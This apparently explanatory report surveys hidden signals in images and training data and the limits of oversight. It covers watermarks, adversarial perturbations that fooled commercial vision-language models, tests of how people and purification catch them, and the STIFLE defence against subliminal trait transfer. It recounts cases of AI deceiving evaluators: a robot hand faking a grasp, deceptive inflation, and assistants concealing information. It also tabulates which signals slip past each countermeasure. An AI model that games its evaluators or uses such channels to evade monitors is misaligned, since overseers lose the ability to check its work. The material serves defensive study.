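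One of the methods they describe, *spread-spectrum* watermarking, adds a weak pattern to a great many pixel values. The image is divided into 32 segments, each of which stores one bit. A secret key generates a random-looking pattern p of +1s and −1s for each segment. To store the bit b, which is also +1 or −1, the program changes each pixel value x to

y = x + b · α · p,

where α is the strength of the mark. To read the bit, the detector subtracts the segment's average, multiplies each value by the matching entry of p and averages the results. The pattern contributes b · α, because p × p is always 1. The picture itself contributes almost nothing, because its values have no connection with the pattern and mostly cancel out.

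In a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, each segment has 98,304 values. If these typically vary by about 50 levels, the picture's contribution is about

50 / √98,304 ≈ 0.16.

With α = 1, the mark contributes +1 or −1, about six times as much, so the detector can read the bit reliably even though no pixel value has changed by more than one level. Reading the bit this way requires multiplying by a pattern that only someone with the key has.

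Spreading each bit so widely makes the mark durable. Random noise of 3 levels, which ruined the photographs CycleGAN hid in its maps, would barely affect this average. Cropping or resizing is a greater threat because it misaligns the pixels with the pattern, unless the detector can realign them. Guan and colleagues compared five methods and found that a spread-spectrum mark in the image's coarse structure resisted blurring well.

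Invisible watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao and colleagues added noise to watermarked images and had a generative model reconstruct them. This removed several kinds of invisible watermark while keeping the images similar to the ones they started with.

The main alternative to a watermark is a signed record of the image's origin, stored in the image file. C2PA, an industry coalition, publishes the best-known standard. The record can hold far more detail than a watermark, but anyone can remove it, and a platform may accidentally delete it when re-encoding uploaded pictures.

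Watermarks are widely but unevenly used. Google announced in May 2025 that its SynthID system had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content. That year, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in only 38%. People can also run freely available generators on their own computers and leave the watermark out. So although a watermark is good evidence that an image came from a particular company's system, a missing one is no evidence that the image came from a camera.

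Several governments have made it a legal requirement to mark AI-generated content. The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect, as far as is technically feasible. The Act set a start date of August 2, 2026 for this requirement, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027. Since September 2025, China has required a hidden label in the file's data and, in many cases, a visible notice. It also encourages watermarks. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, also set a start date of August 2, 2026. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting it.

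A hidden label can also reveal more than its viewers or even its maker expect. Guan and colleagues propose storing a signed code for the user's identity in every generated image. Investigators would decode it only after a classifier had flagged a post as harmful, but anyone else who gained access to the decoder could use the same code to identify an anonymous critic.

The 2023 study by Veerabadran and colleagues tested only adversarial perturbations aimed at categories such as "cat" or "truck". The Decoder's *Human perception can be subtly influenced by watermarked AI images* suggests the study found that watermarks influence people, although the article's own description shows that no watermarks were tested. A spread-spectrum watermark comes from a random key and has no connection with cats or trucks, so the study gives no reason to expect such a watermark to bias people towards either.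 The Decoder adds that SynthID may work differently from the perturbations in the study.

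## Tests of human inspection, machine screening and more human-like vision

A program can find white text on a white page by comparing the colour of the letters with the background. A perturbation has no letters to search for, so the simplest check is to ask a person whether the picture looks altered.

### Can people spot an altered picture?

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, gave this task to 330 people recruited online. They first showed each person an original picture and a copy perturbed at ε = 8, then a pair with ε = 1 to show how hard the task could be. Each person then judged 50 pictures of birds, consisting of ten original photographs and copies of each at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

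Participants almost always missed the changes at ε = 1 and did poorly at ε = 2. They spotted most of the altered pictures at ε = 4 and more than 80% at ε = 8. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the same collection of bird pictures already failed at ε = 1, where its accuracy fell to 0.15% from 73.7% on the originals. An attacker who wants to fool that classifier therefore has no reason to use a perturbation that people would notice.

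A detection rate means little without the *false-alarm rate*, the share of untouched pictures that people call altered. Someone who called every picture altered would have a perfect detection rate at every ε. Participants probably made few false alarms, because they rarely called the copies at ε = 1 altered, and those copies look almost the same as the originals. The task was easier than real inspection, however, because four in five pictures were altered and participants also saw other versions of each photograph.

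Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, showed people 25 perturbed and 25 untouched pictures in random order and told them to look for perturbations. At ε = 16, people flagged 42% of the altered pictures and 2% of the untouched ones. At ε = 8, they flagged 27.4% of the altered pictures and 6.9% of the untouched ones. People made more false alarms as well as more misses when the changes were fainter, perhaps because those who could see no obvious tampering became suspicious of ordinary blemishes.

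The two studies report very different detection rates at ε = 8, over 80% and 27.4%. This may be partly because perturbations with the same ε can arrange their changes differently. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attack methods at ε = 16. Ten people each saw ten pictures from each method and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the pictures from one method, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because each person had to pick half of the pictures, all of which were altered, these figures rank the methods but aren't true detection rates. The method picked most often changed each value by about 14 levels on average, slightly less than the method picked 54% of the time. Neither ε nor the average size of the change is enough to predict what people will notice.

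Human inspection is more useful when the model is harder to fool. With one of the two methods that people picked about 30% of the time, Zhao and colleagues got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to describe the attacker's chosen scene in 13% of trials at ε = 4, 44% at ε = 8 and 60% to 68% at ε = 16. An attacker therefore needs a fairly strong perturbation to fool Astra reliably, and people have some chance of seeing it, though they still missed 58% of the altered pictures at ε = 16.

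Expertise is of limited help in spotting altered images. In 2021, Shandong Wu's group at the University of Pittsburgh reported in *Nature Communications* that mammograms it had altered with a generative network made a diagnostic program misclassify 69.1% of the cases it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images. The network had changed the parts of the picture that mattered for diagnosis, so the images were more like forgeries than photographs with faint noise added.

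### Inspection outside the laboratory

At least half of the pictures in the two perturbation tests were altered, but a reviewer in an ordinary job may see very few altered pictures. Suppose that 100 pictures in 100,000 carry a perturbation of ε = 8. At the rates that Zhao and colleagues measured, reviewers would flag about 27 of those 100, along with about 6,900 untouched pictures. About one flag in 250 would be correct, or about one in 49 at ε = 16. Reviewers who find that nearly all their flags are wrong have good reason to stop flagging pictures.

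Trust in an AI system can also weaken inspection. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, simulated a person repeatedly deciding whether to accept an AI system's answers. More frequent attacks were not always more effective, because obvious errors made the simulated user stop relying on the system. An attacker could do more with fewer perturbations by waiting until a run of correct answers had built up trust. Because the study simulated human trust, real reviewers may behave differently.

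Few researchers have tested adversarial examples on real people. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They may have missed some, because a program narrowed the list before anyone checked it by hand, but even several times as many would be a tiny share of the field.

Checking for tampering also cannot reveal a message like the one in Fable's drawing of a lake under the stars, because nobody altered the drawing after Fable made it.

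### Destroying a signal without finding it

An overseer can instead change every picture slightly before a model receives it. This avoids false alarms because nobody has to decide which pictures are suspicious, though every picture loses some detail. The changes can also destroy a perfectly secure hidden message, because such a message is safe only from a passive warden, who inspects pictures without altering them.

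Random noise hides small differences between pixels. Suppose a sender writes each bit as a grey value of 199 or 201, and the overseer adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 levels. A receiver who checks whether the value is above or below 200 reads a single pixel correctly only about 63% of the time. But if the sender repeats the bit across 100 pixels and the receiver averages them, the noise's standard deviation falls to 0.3 levels, and the receiver reads the bit correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Noise therefore reduces how much a sender can hide, but a short message may still get through.

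Resizing a picture to half its width and height can also replace each block of four pixels with their average. This removes a pattern that raises two of the values in each block and lowers the other two by the same amount, but a pattern that raises every value in a large area survives.

JPEG compression rounds the strength of each wave pattern in the picture to a multiple of some step. The finest waves in most photographs have strengths near zero. With a step of 20, adding 7 to a strength of 0 gives 7, which rounds back to 0. A coarse wave might have a strength of 87, which rounds to 80. Adding 7 gives 94, which rounds to 100, so in this case compression makes the change larger. JPEG also generally uses smaller steps for coarse waves than for fine ones. Compression therefore erases faint changes to fine detail, like those in CycleGAN's maps, much more reliably than changes to broad shapes.

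Zhao and colleagues tested their perturbations against compression and a stronger treatment called *purification*. Purification adds random noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, to rebuild a clean version. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation but also more of the original picture. The table shows how often the attack still worked on three older commercial models.

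| Treatment | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

Ordinary compression did little to protect two of the three models. Heavy purification stopped almost every attack, but Zhao and colleagues describe it as close to regenerating the image. That may be acceptable for a holiday photograph but not for a medical scan, where the generator could replace an unusual detail with a more typical one. An attacker who knows which treatment the overseer uses can also search for a perturbation that survives it.

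Having a model reason more about the picture did not help much either. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, sometimes described a picture as glitchy or examined an uncertain area more closely, but its final answer usually still matched the attacker's scene. The attack succeeded in 98% of trials.

None of these treatments works well against a message in the visible layout of a picture, such as the height codes in Fable's drawings. Halving the size of the lake scene halves the height of every star but keeps their order and proportions. To destroy such a code, an overseer would have to rearrange the scene, for example by having a model describe the picture in words and drawing a new one from the description.

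### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

Training data needs a different kind of screening, because a trait can pass to a student model even when no single example looks suspicious. In one experiment in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model that favoured lions continued lists of people's names. A simple filter accepted 24,857 of the lists. GPT-4.1 then removed those that seemed to refer to lions, which left 5,590. The names it most often removed included "Lionel" and "Leo", so it was finding real hints. Students trained on the remaining lists still came to favour lions.

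Most earlier defences require the overseer to know the trait. One of them, *inoculation prompting*, adds to the training examples the instruction that produced the trait, so that the student is less likely to show it without that instruction. An overseer who doesn't know the teacher's trait cannot write the instruction. Egan and colleagues developed STIFLE for this situation. It looks for the trait in a model's weights, assuming that the trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while different tasks teach different skills.

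The overseer first collects several datasets that the suspect teacher generated for different tasks. Separate copies of the same base model then train on one dataset each. Let Δⱼ be the change in the weights caused by dataset j. For any direction v in the space of weights, with length 1, the overlap Δⱼ·v measures how far that dataset moved the model in that direction. Egan and colleagues define the direction's *inconsistency* as

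ρ = (variance of the overlaps) / (average overlap)².

Inconsistency is low for a trait that every dataset transmits about equally and high for a skill that matters for only some tasks.

Take three datasets and two directions, one for a trait and one for a skill. Suppose the overlaps with the trait are 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and the overlaps with the skill are 9, 3 and 3. The averages are 1 and 5, so the average change in the weights mostly reflects the skill. STIFLE divides each average by its variance. This gives

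1 / 0.0067 ≈ 150 for the trait, and 5 / 8 ≈ 0.6 for the skill,

and the result points almost entirely towards the trait. With many directions, the same calculation is

û ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is a matrix that records how the changes vary together. Egan and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the squared share of û that points away from the trait is at most about (ρ_trait / ρ_skill)². In the example, that limit is 0.04%.

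The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B with nine favourite animals and ten tasks, which included continuing lists of numbers or minerals, writing code and summarising news. For each task, they calculated the direction from the other nine tasks. As they gradually removed this direction from the student trained on that task, the student named the teacher's animal less often. On every task where they measured performance, they found a setting that removed the preference without harming performance. They did not measure performance on the coding task.

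To identify the trait, the researchers changed the student much further along the same direction. When the change was roughly five to eight times as large as the one needed to cancel the student's movement in that direction, the student mentioned the animal even when asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" An overseer could notice this without first guessing that the trait involved animals. By then, the student was no longer good at its task, and still larger changes made it produce nonsense.

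The experiments measured how strongly the students expressed the trait, but they do not provide a detection rate for unknown traits or a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is missing because the tests of STIFLE used teachers that had a favourite animal. The calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no trait to find, and a person must then decide what it means. That person could easily recognise a preference for an animal in an answer about France, but might have trouble recognising a slight tendency to flatter the user.

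STIFLE also needs several varied datasets from one teacher, so a developer with only one cannot use it. The trait must not be necessary for the tasks, and it must affect the datasets about equally. Egan and colleagues made the second condition easy to meet by giving the teacher the same system prompt for every task. They argue that a trait passed on unevenly is less dangerous because the student will not acquire it reliably. This is less reassuring for a trait that appears only after a particular trigger, because it could affect the datasets unevenly and still appear every time someone used the trigger. Egan and colleagues leave such traits to future work.

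Other kinds of screening also depend on assumptions about the signal. Compression works only if the signal is in detail that the picture can lose, and a content filter only if the signal means something to the person or model applying it.

### Training networks to see more as people do

Inspection and screening leave the perceptual gap in place. Developers could instead try to narrow it by training networks to rely on the features that people use.

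Redgrave and Czajka tested one such method alongside their survey. Standard adversarial training perturbs the whole picture, which discourages a network from using any delicate feature. They perturbed only the unimportant parts of each training picture, so the network could still learn delicate features of a bird but not of the branch behind it. In one version, the important parts were birds that people had outlined, and in another they were pixels selected using a network's gradient. The table shows how often a ResNet-50 then named the right species out of 200 when the attacker could change any part of the picture.

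| Training | Originals | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 4.6% |
| Adversarial, human outlines | 52.3% | 42.7% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial, network's choice of pixels | 57.2% | 44.0% | 13.7% | 1.6% |
| Milder adversarial, no outlines | 53.2% | 44.0% | 20.9% | 5.6% |

The human outlines improved on standard adversarial training at every strength. But the last method in the table, which trains only on perturbations just strong enough to cause a mistake, did slightly better without any human guidance, so the outlines were not essential to the gain. No version got more than 6% of the pictures right at ε = 8, a strength at which most people in the survey noticed the tampering.

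Another approach uses people's judgments of which things are alike. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate how people pick the odd one out of three pictures, then used it to adjust existing vision models. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgments more closely, both between closely related objects and between broad categories, and performed better on kinds of pictures that differed from their training data. This robustness is different from resistance to perturbations, because a network could learn that a dog is more like a fish than like a truck and still label the dog a truck when faint speckle is added to the picture.

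Networks trained on brain data provide a more direct test. *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a network trained both to label pictures and to predict how a chosen region of the human brain would respond to them, based on scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, compared networks guided by seven regions along the brain's pathway for recognising objects. The guided networks kept more of their accuracy under attack than an ordinary network, and the gain was larger for regions later in the pathway. They also did better than networks guided by random signals or by brain responses to the wrong pictures, so the benefit came from information in the brain data and not merely from the extra task.

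Shao and colleagues also investigated why the guidance works. The guided networks relied less on very fine detail and more on coarse and medium detail. Ranking the networks by robustness gave almost the same order as ranking them by reliance on one medium band, which earlier research had found to be critical for human recognition (the correlation was 0.98). But other networks trained directly to rely on that band became less robust, and training networks to rely on coarse detail helped only modestly. The shift away from fine detail is probably a side effect of learning more brain-like features, so an overseer cannot get the same benefit just by blurring the pictures.

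Networks can also be robust without making brain-like decisions. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) used neural recordings from two monkeys looking at pictures in eight categories. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the pattern of neural activity that best separated the two and used it to score how strongly each picture counted as one or the other. They scored the pictures the same way for artificial networks, then measured how well the scores matched picture by picture. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys, but averaged 0.29 between a monkey and an ordinary network and 0.27 between a monkey and a network that had been made robust.

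The robustified networks agreed much more closely with one another, at 0.69. Adversarial training seems to have led them to classify pictures similarly to one another, but no more like the monkeys. Across 43 ordinary networks, those that were more accurate on a standard set of photographs tended to match the monkeys less well. With only two monkeys, the figure of 0.57 is an uncertain estimate of how much brains differ, but the finding that adversarial training did not improve the match with the monkeys does not depend on it.

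A network that sees more like a person may also make more human-like mistakes. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, tested a classifier that examines a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from many of its layers. Other researchers had reported reducing its accuracy to almost zero. Fort found that an error in their program had let the perturbation grow with each round, to as much as 160 levels instead of the allowed 8. With the limit enforced, the classifier was still more than 20% accurate on a collection with 100 classes, though Fort calls this figure preliminary.

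Fort then showed a lecture audience two of the pictures that had fooled the classifier and had them choose from a short list of labels. Most agreed with the classifier, labeling a perturbed house as a road and a perturbed sea as a mountain. A test with only two pictures and a short list of labels is weak evidence, but the result fits the finding that perturbations from more human-like networks influence people more.

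### What the newest models still fail to see

The leading models of late 2026 still make visual mistakes that people rarely make. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers across the exam. More reasoning time helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols.

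The 73% is a share of the models' mistakes, not their error rate. It also depends on the questions, which Kelly and colleagues chose partly because a failure on them would be surprising. Other tests using different material have found a similar pattern. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception and only 5% to abstract reasoning.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive puzzles in three-dimensional scenes. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Misreading the screenshot, most often by misjudging depth, caused 57.1% of the leading models' failures. These models clicked where they intended but often misread the result of their own actions, so looking again did not reliably correct the first misreading.

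Using several models does not always solve the problem, because they can share the same weakness. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models each tried 2,876 visual questions three times. All eight failed all three attempts on 16% of the questions, and on 62% of those that required counting. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but another model was better at perceiving colours.

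*FlowBench* (2026) suggests that models can also judge some visual scenes better than people do. It asked people and models how a scene would look after something in it moved. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, GPT-6 Astra was right 85.6% of the time and people 71.3%, though the comparison is approximate because they answered different sets of questions. When the movement changed which object was in front, people were right only 54% of the time, and every wrong answer they gave had been correct before the movement.

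None of these five tests contained a hidden signal, but they matter for oversight because developers may use such models to check images that no person has time to inspect. A model that misjudges depth or miscounts mugs may also miss a message written in the heights of forty stars, unless it uses a program to measure them. It may even miss something that a person would see immediately.

### Which signals each countermeasure catches

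Some entries in the table follow from how a countermeasure works, because nobody has tested every pairing.

| Countermeasure | Catches or removes | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| People looking for tampering | Some perturbations at ε = 4 and above | Most perturbations at ε = 1 or 2; codes in ordinary-looking layouts; traits in training data |
| Compression, noise and resizing | Dense codes in fine detail, such as CycleGAN's | Perturbations of broad shapes; repeated bits; codes in visible layout |
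| Heavy purification | Most perturbations, including some that survive compression | Layout codes that the rebuilt picture preserves |
| Content filters on training data | Words and themes that hint at a trait | Traits carried by data with no readable hint |
| STIFLE | Traits that affect many varied datasets about equally | Traits in a single available dataset; possibly traits that need a trigger |
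| More human-like vision | Some small perturbations that exploit features people ignore | Changes that mislead people too; codes in visible layout; traits in text data |

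## Would aligning an AI system's goals be enough?

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems and people must share concepts before they can share values. In their example, a young child and an adult may both want to share juice fairly but disagree about how. Young children think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. A child who fills both glasses to the same height gives one person more, although there is nothing wrong with the child's goal.

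It is hard to tell whether an AI system's mistake comes from its goals or its perception. A simulated robot hand from 2017 shows how easily the two are confused.

### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots on human approval. A person watched two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict these choices, and the robot learned to act in ways that the network scored highly. One robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, made in under an hour.

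On another task, a robot trained with this method to grasp objects instead placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

Training would favour the pose because evaluators would approve it more often than a real attempt. As a made-up example, suppose real attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the pose always looks like a grasp. If evaluators approve 90% of the clips that look like a grasp and none that look like a miss, they will approve 54% of real attempts and 90% of poses. If they could see depth, they would approve none of the poses.

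The developers and evaluators wanted the right thing, and the training signal accurately recorded what the evaluators approved of. The error arose because the evaluators saw a flat picture, which did not show how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, which supports this explanation.

The finished robot nevertheless had the wrong goal, in the sense that it had learned to produce the appearance of a grasp. It learned this because of a gap in its evaluators' perception. Christiano and colleagues avoided a similar gap in other tasks by removing the standard scoring rules' penalties for large torques (twisting forces) at the robot's joints. They did so because a person watching a clip cannot see torque, so approval alone could teach the robot very little about it.

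*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) generalises the problem. Let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s. The evaluator sees only part of s and rates it at G_obs(s), the average value of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each possibility is. Training on approval maximises G_obs instead of G.

Lang and colleagues proved that when this leads to the wrong behaviour, the system differs from one that pursues the true aim in at least one of two ways. It may make the evaluator overrate its work more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, as when an assistant hides error messages from a failed software installation. Or it may give up real value to avoid being underrated, as when an assistant fills the screen with details that the user didn't want. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

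Lang and colleagues also tried adjusting the training method to account for what the evaluator could see. In four small tests, the standard method never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted one found it in three, once by luck. But the adjusted method requires information about what the evaluator believes after each observation. Even with that information, the evaluator's choices sometimes fit several aims equally well.

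### Good aims and bad information

Hidden signals can arise without a bad aim, which is one argument for treating perception as a separate problem. If no one's aims caused a signal, correcting a system's goals may not remove it. The map-translation networks and subliminal learning are evidence that such signals arise, but they don't show that serious harm would remain after alignment. In the map experiment, the scoring rule rewarded hidden detail. In the subliminal learning experiments, the dangerous answers came from students of a misaligned teacher, and an aligned teacher would have no hostility to pass on.

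An aligned teacher model might still pass on a mistake, such as a tendency to misread certain pictures. The tendency might spread as digit recognition did between the small networks in Cloud and colleagues' experiment, though the researchers did not test for this.

A second argument is that an attacker can alter a picture to change a system's beliefs, and therefore its actions, without changing its goals. When Zhao and colleagues perturbed pictures, GPT-6 Astra often described the scene the attacker had chosen. A model with perfect goals could sincerely give the same description and then act on it.

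Hidden instructions fit this argument less well. A model that obeys white text on a white page has usually read the words correctly. Its mistake is to follow someone with no authority over it. A model that fully shared its user's aims would ignore the instructions unless it mistook them for the user's own.

### Whether shared concepts must come first

*TouchAI* (2024), a study of how well language models represent people's descriptions of fabrics, calls perceptual alignment a prerequisite for broader alignment between people and AI. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed argument for a claim of this kind, about systems that learn what people want by watching what they do.

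Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through an unlocked building. She thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows about the unlocked building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues built this situation into three simple mazes. The simulated walker did not realise it could cross some squares, and could reach its preferred goal in only one maze. A program that inferred only the walker's preferences confidently picked the wrong goal. Another program, which also inferred what the walker had noticed, picked the right one. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to the second program's.

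The paper also gives an upper limit on how far the performance of the two kinds of learner can differ:

d × γR / (1 − γ)².

Here R is the largest reward for a single step, γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and d is the largest mismatch between what an action leads to and what the person expects. If R = 1, γ = 0.9, and the person assigns 5% of the probability to the wrong outcomes for one action, then d = 0.1. The limit on lost reward is then 9, out of a maximum possible total of 10. A small misunderstanding could therefore eliminate almost all of the reward, although the formula only limits the loss and does not predict it.

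The successful program kept its own information about which squares were passable and added a model of what the walker had missed, rather than adopting the walker's view of the maze. This supports a weaker claim than the paper's title does. To learn people's values from their behaviour, a system needs a model of what people perceive, but it does not have to perceive the same things.

A person can also misunderstand what a machine is able to do. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) describes a person who asks a household robot for tea and suggests using a ladder to fetch the good leaves. The person doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. If the robot makes tea as quickly as possible, it will use the poor leaves at the bottom of the cupboard. Asking the person whether tea is all they want would not help much, because people don't mention requirements they can't imagine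 the robot failing to meet, such as using water. Mechergui and Sreedharan instead have the robot work out what the person expected the plan to achieve, then ask about parts of that result.

Perceptual gaps make such omissions likely, because people don't tell a classifier to ignore a speckle pattern they have never noticed. Information about what people can see would help a system fill in the missing instruction, but only if the system could also detect that it was responding to the speckle.

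### Getting a model to report what it knows

An overseer can check a report only against what the overseer can see or work out. Beyond that point, a true report and a plausible false one look alike, so feedback cannot favour the true one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers this problem central to alignment. It uses the term *eliciting latent knowledge* for the task of getting a model to report what it knows, even when the sensors mislead people.

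*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. For each possible plan, the system predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose plans whose videos look good to them. One such plan might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict that video correctly, the system must in some sense represent the swap, even though the video doesn't show it.

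The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well on those cases: a *direct translator*, which puts the system's internal information into human terms, and a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, which is when the answer matters. If the people who supply the training answers make mistakes, the human simulator even scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

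Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several remedies. In one, a person plans a theft that fools other viewers and then supplies the correct answer. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer. A reporter of the latter kind would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands. Another remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, since a reporter that imitates a human has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translating the system's knowledge becomes more complicated as its model of the world grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could eventually favour the imitator.

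These counterexamples show what could happen, not what usually does, because the researchers rejected any remedy that could conceivably fail. In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that correct feedback can, in certain circumstances, give an AI system an incentive to answer honestly. But the robot hand's evaluators could not have given correct feedback from their view. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it which kind is judging it, in the hope that it will then answer as an ideal evaluator would want.

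The robot hand and the vault are versions of the same problem, and a better view was enough to solve it for the hand. Christiano, Cotra and Xu support adding independent sensors to the vault, but they doubt that this would be enough against a system capable of very sophisticated plans.

The vault example is weaker evidence that perception would still be a problem after goal alignment. The human simulator exists because training rewarded answers that people found convincing. A system whose goal was already for people to know the truth would try to be a direct translator. The example therefore shows how a perceptual gap can keep developers from aligning a system's goals, or from checking whether they have.

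### The case that goals are what matter

One of several opposing arguments is that a channel does harm only if someone exploits it. Anwar and colleagues' measure of hidden content reflects a similar idea, since it counts a message only if it helps a receiver do something. But the robot hand misled its evaluators without anyone exploiting the channel, and in Cloud and colleagues' experiments a misaligned teacher harmed its students without being told to. A better version of the argument, which fits both cases, is that harm requires a bad aim or a badly chosen training signal somewhere.

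Another argument is that outside attackers are a computer security problem. This works well for hidden text, because software can show an overseer everything the model receives. It works less well for perturbations, because the overseer can already see the whole image and still misses the signal. Even if security specialists should be the ones to fix this, the fix may involve changing how the model sees.

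There is also good evidence that instruments can reveal what people miss. White lines fixed the view of the robot hand, contrast enhancement exposed the texture in the generated maps, and Egan and colleagues' method found preferences that no reader could see. But each tool suits only some kinds of signal, so an overseer who doesn't know what to look for cannot be sure of choosing the right one.

The most ambitious argument is that a model that wants its overseers to be informed would tell them what it notices. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) tested this mathematically in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. They studied an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly but doesn't know at first exactly what those goals are. They found three reasons such an assistant might still hide information.

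The assistant may have no other way to communicate. Suppose a person is choosing a version of software from a list, and only the assistant knows which versions will work. If it can't speak, it does best by removing the versions that won't work. It may also disguise the options to learn what the person prefers. Emmons and colleagues proved that free communication in both directions removes the need for either kind of concealment. They add that, in practice, communication takes time and people and AI systems may misunderstand each other.

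The remaining reason is human error. In one example, a person must choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact value, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so a reader of the summary expects it to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose the better of two options with probability

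e^v / (e^v + 1),

where v is the difference in expected value. With the summary, the person earns an average of 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93. With the manual, the average is (1 × 0.731 + 7 × 0.999) / 2 ≈ 3.86, because the person often makes a mistake when little is at stake. An assistant that cared only about the result would hide the manual.

This kind of concealment need not deceive anyone, since a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for it. But the result contradicts the claim that a model with good goals will show its overseer everything. Developers who want full disclosure would have to specify it as a separate goal.

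### Signals that a model does not know it carries

Even a model whose goal is to disclose everything can report only what it can identify. Cloud and colleagues' student model did not pick up the teacher's preference from reading the number lists, so there is little reason to think a teacher could point out the signal in its own numbers. In the experiments by Egan and colleagues, a preference for whales passed almost completely through a teacher's summaries, while a preference for giraffes did not pass at all. A teacher would have to predict such differences to give a useful warning. At most, it could truthfully report that its output might carry some of its traits, which would alert the overseer without identifying which traits or where in the output they were carried.

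Perturbed images raise a different problem, because an honest model can still misperceive them. Friedl and colleagues define honesty as accurately reporting one's beliefs. By that definition, a model that mistakes the vase in the perturbed photograph for a cat is honest when it reports a cat.

Some proposals base safety on honesty and accept this limit. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that must state its reasoning in ordinary language and is penalised in training when its stated reasons do not support its predictions. The paper offers this as an answer to part of ARC's problem, for knowledge that the model can put into words, which may exclude a faint pattern that has no name.

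According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic mistakes in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Simple programs called *probes* could often still find the correct knowledge in the models' middle layers, which is good evidence that a model can contain information missing from its answers. But a probe tests for the answer to a question that someone has thought to ask, and a model that has misread a picture may not contain the correct answer.

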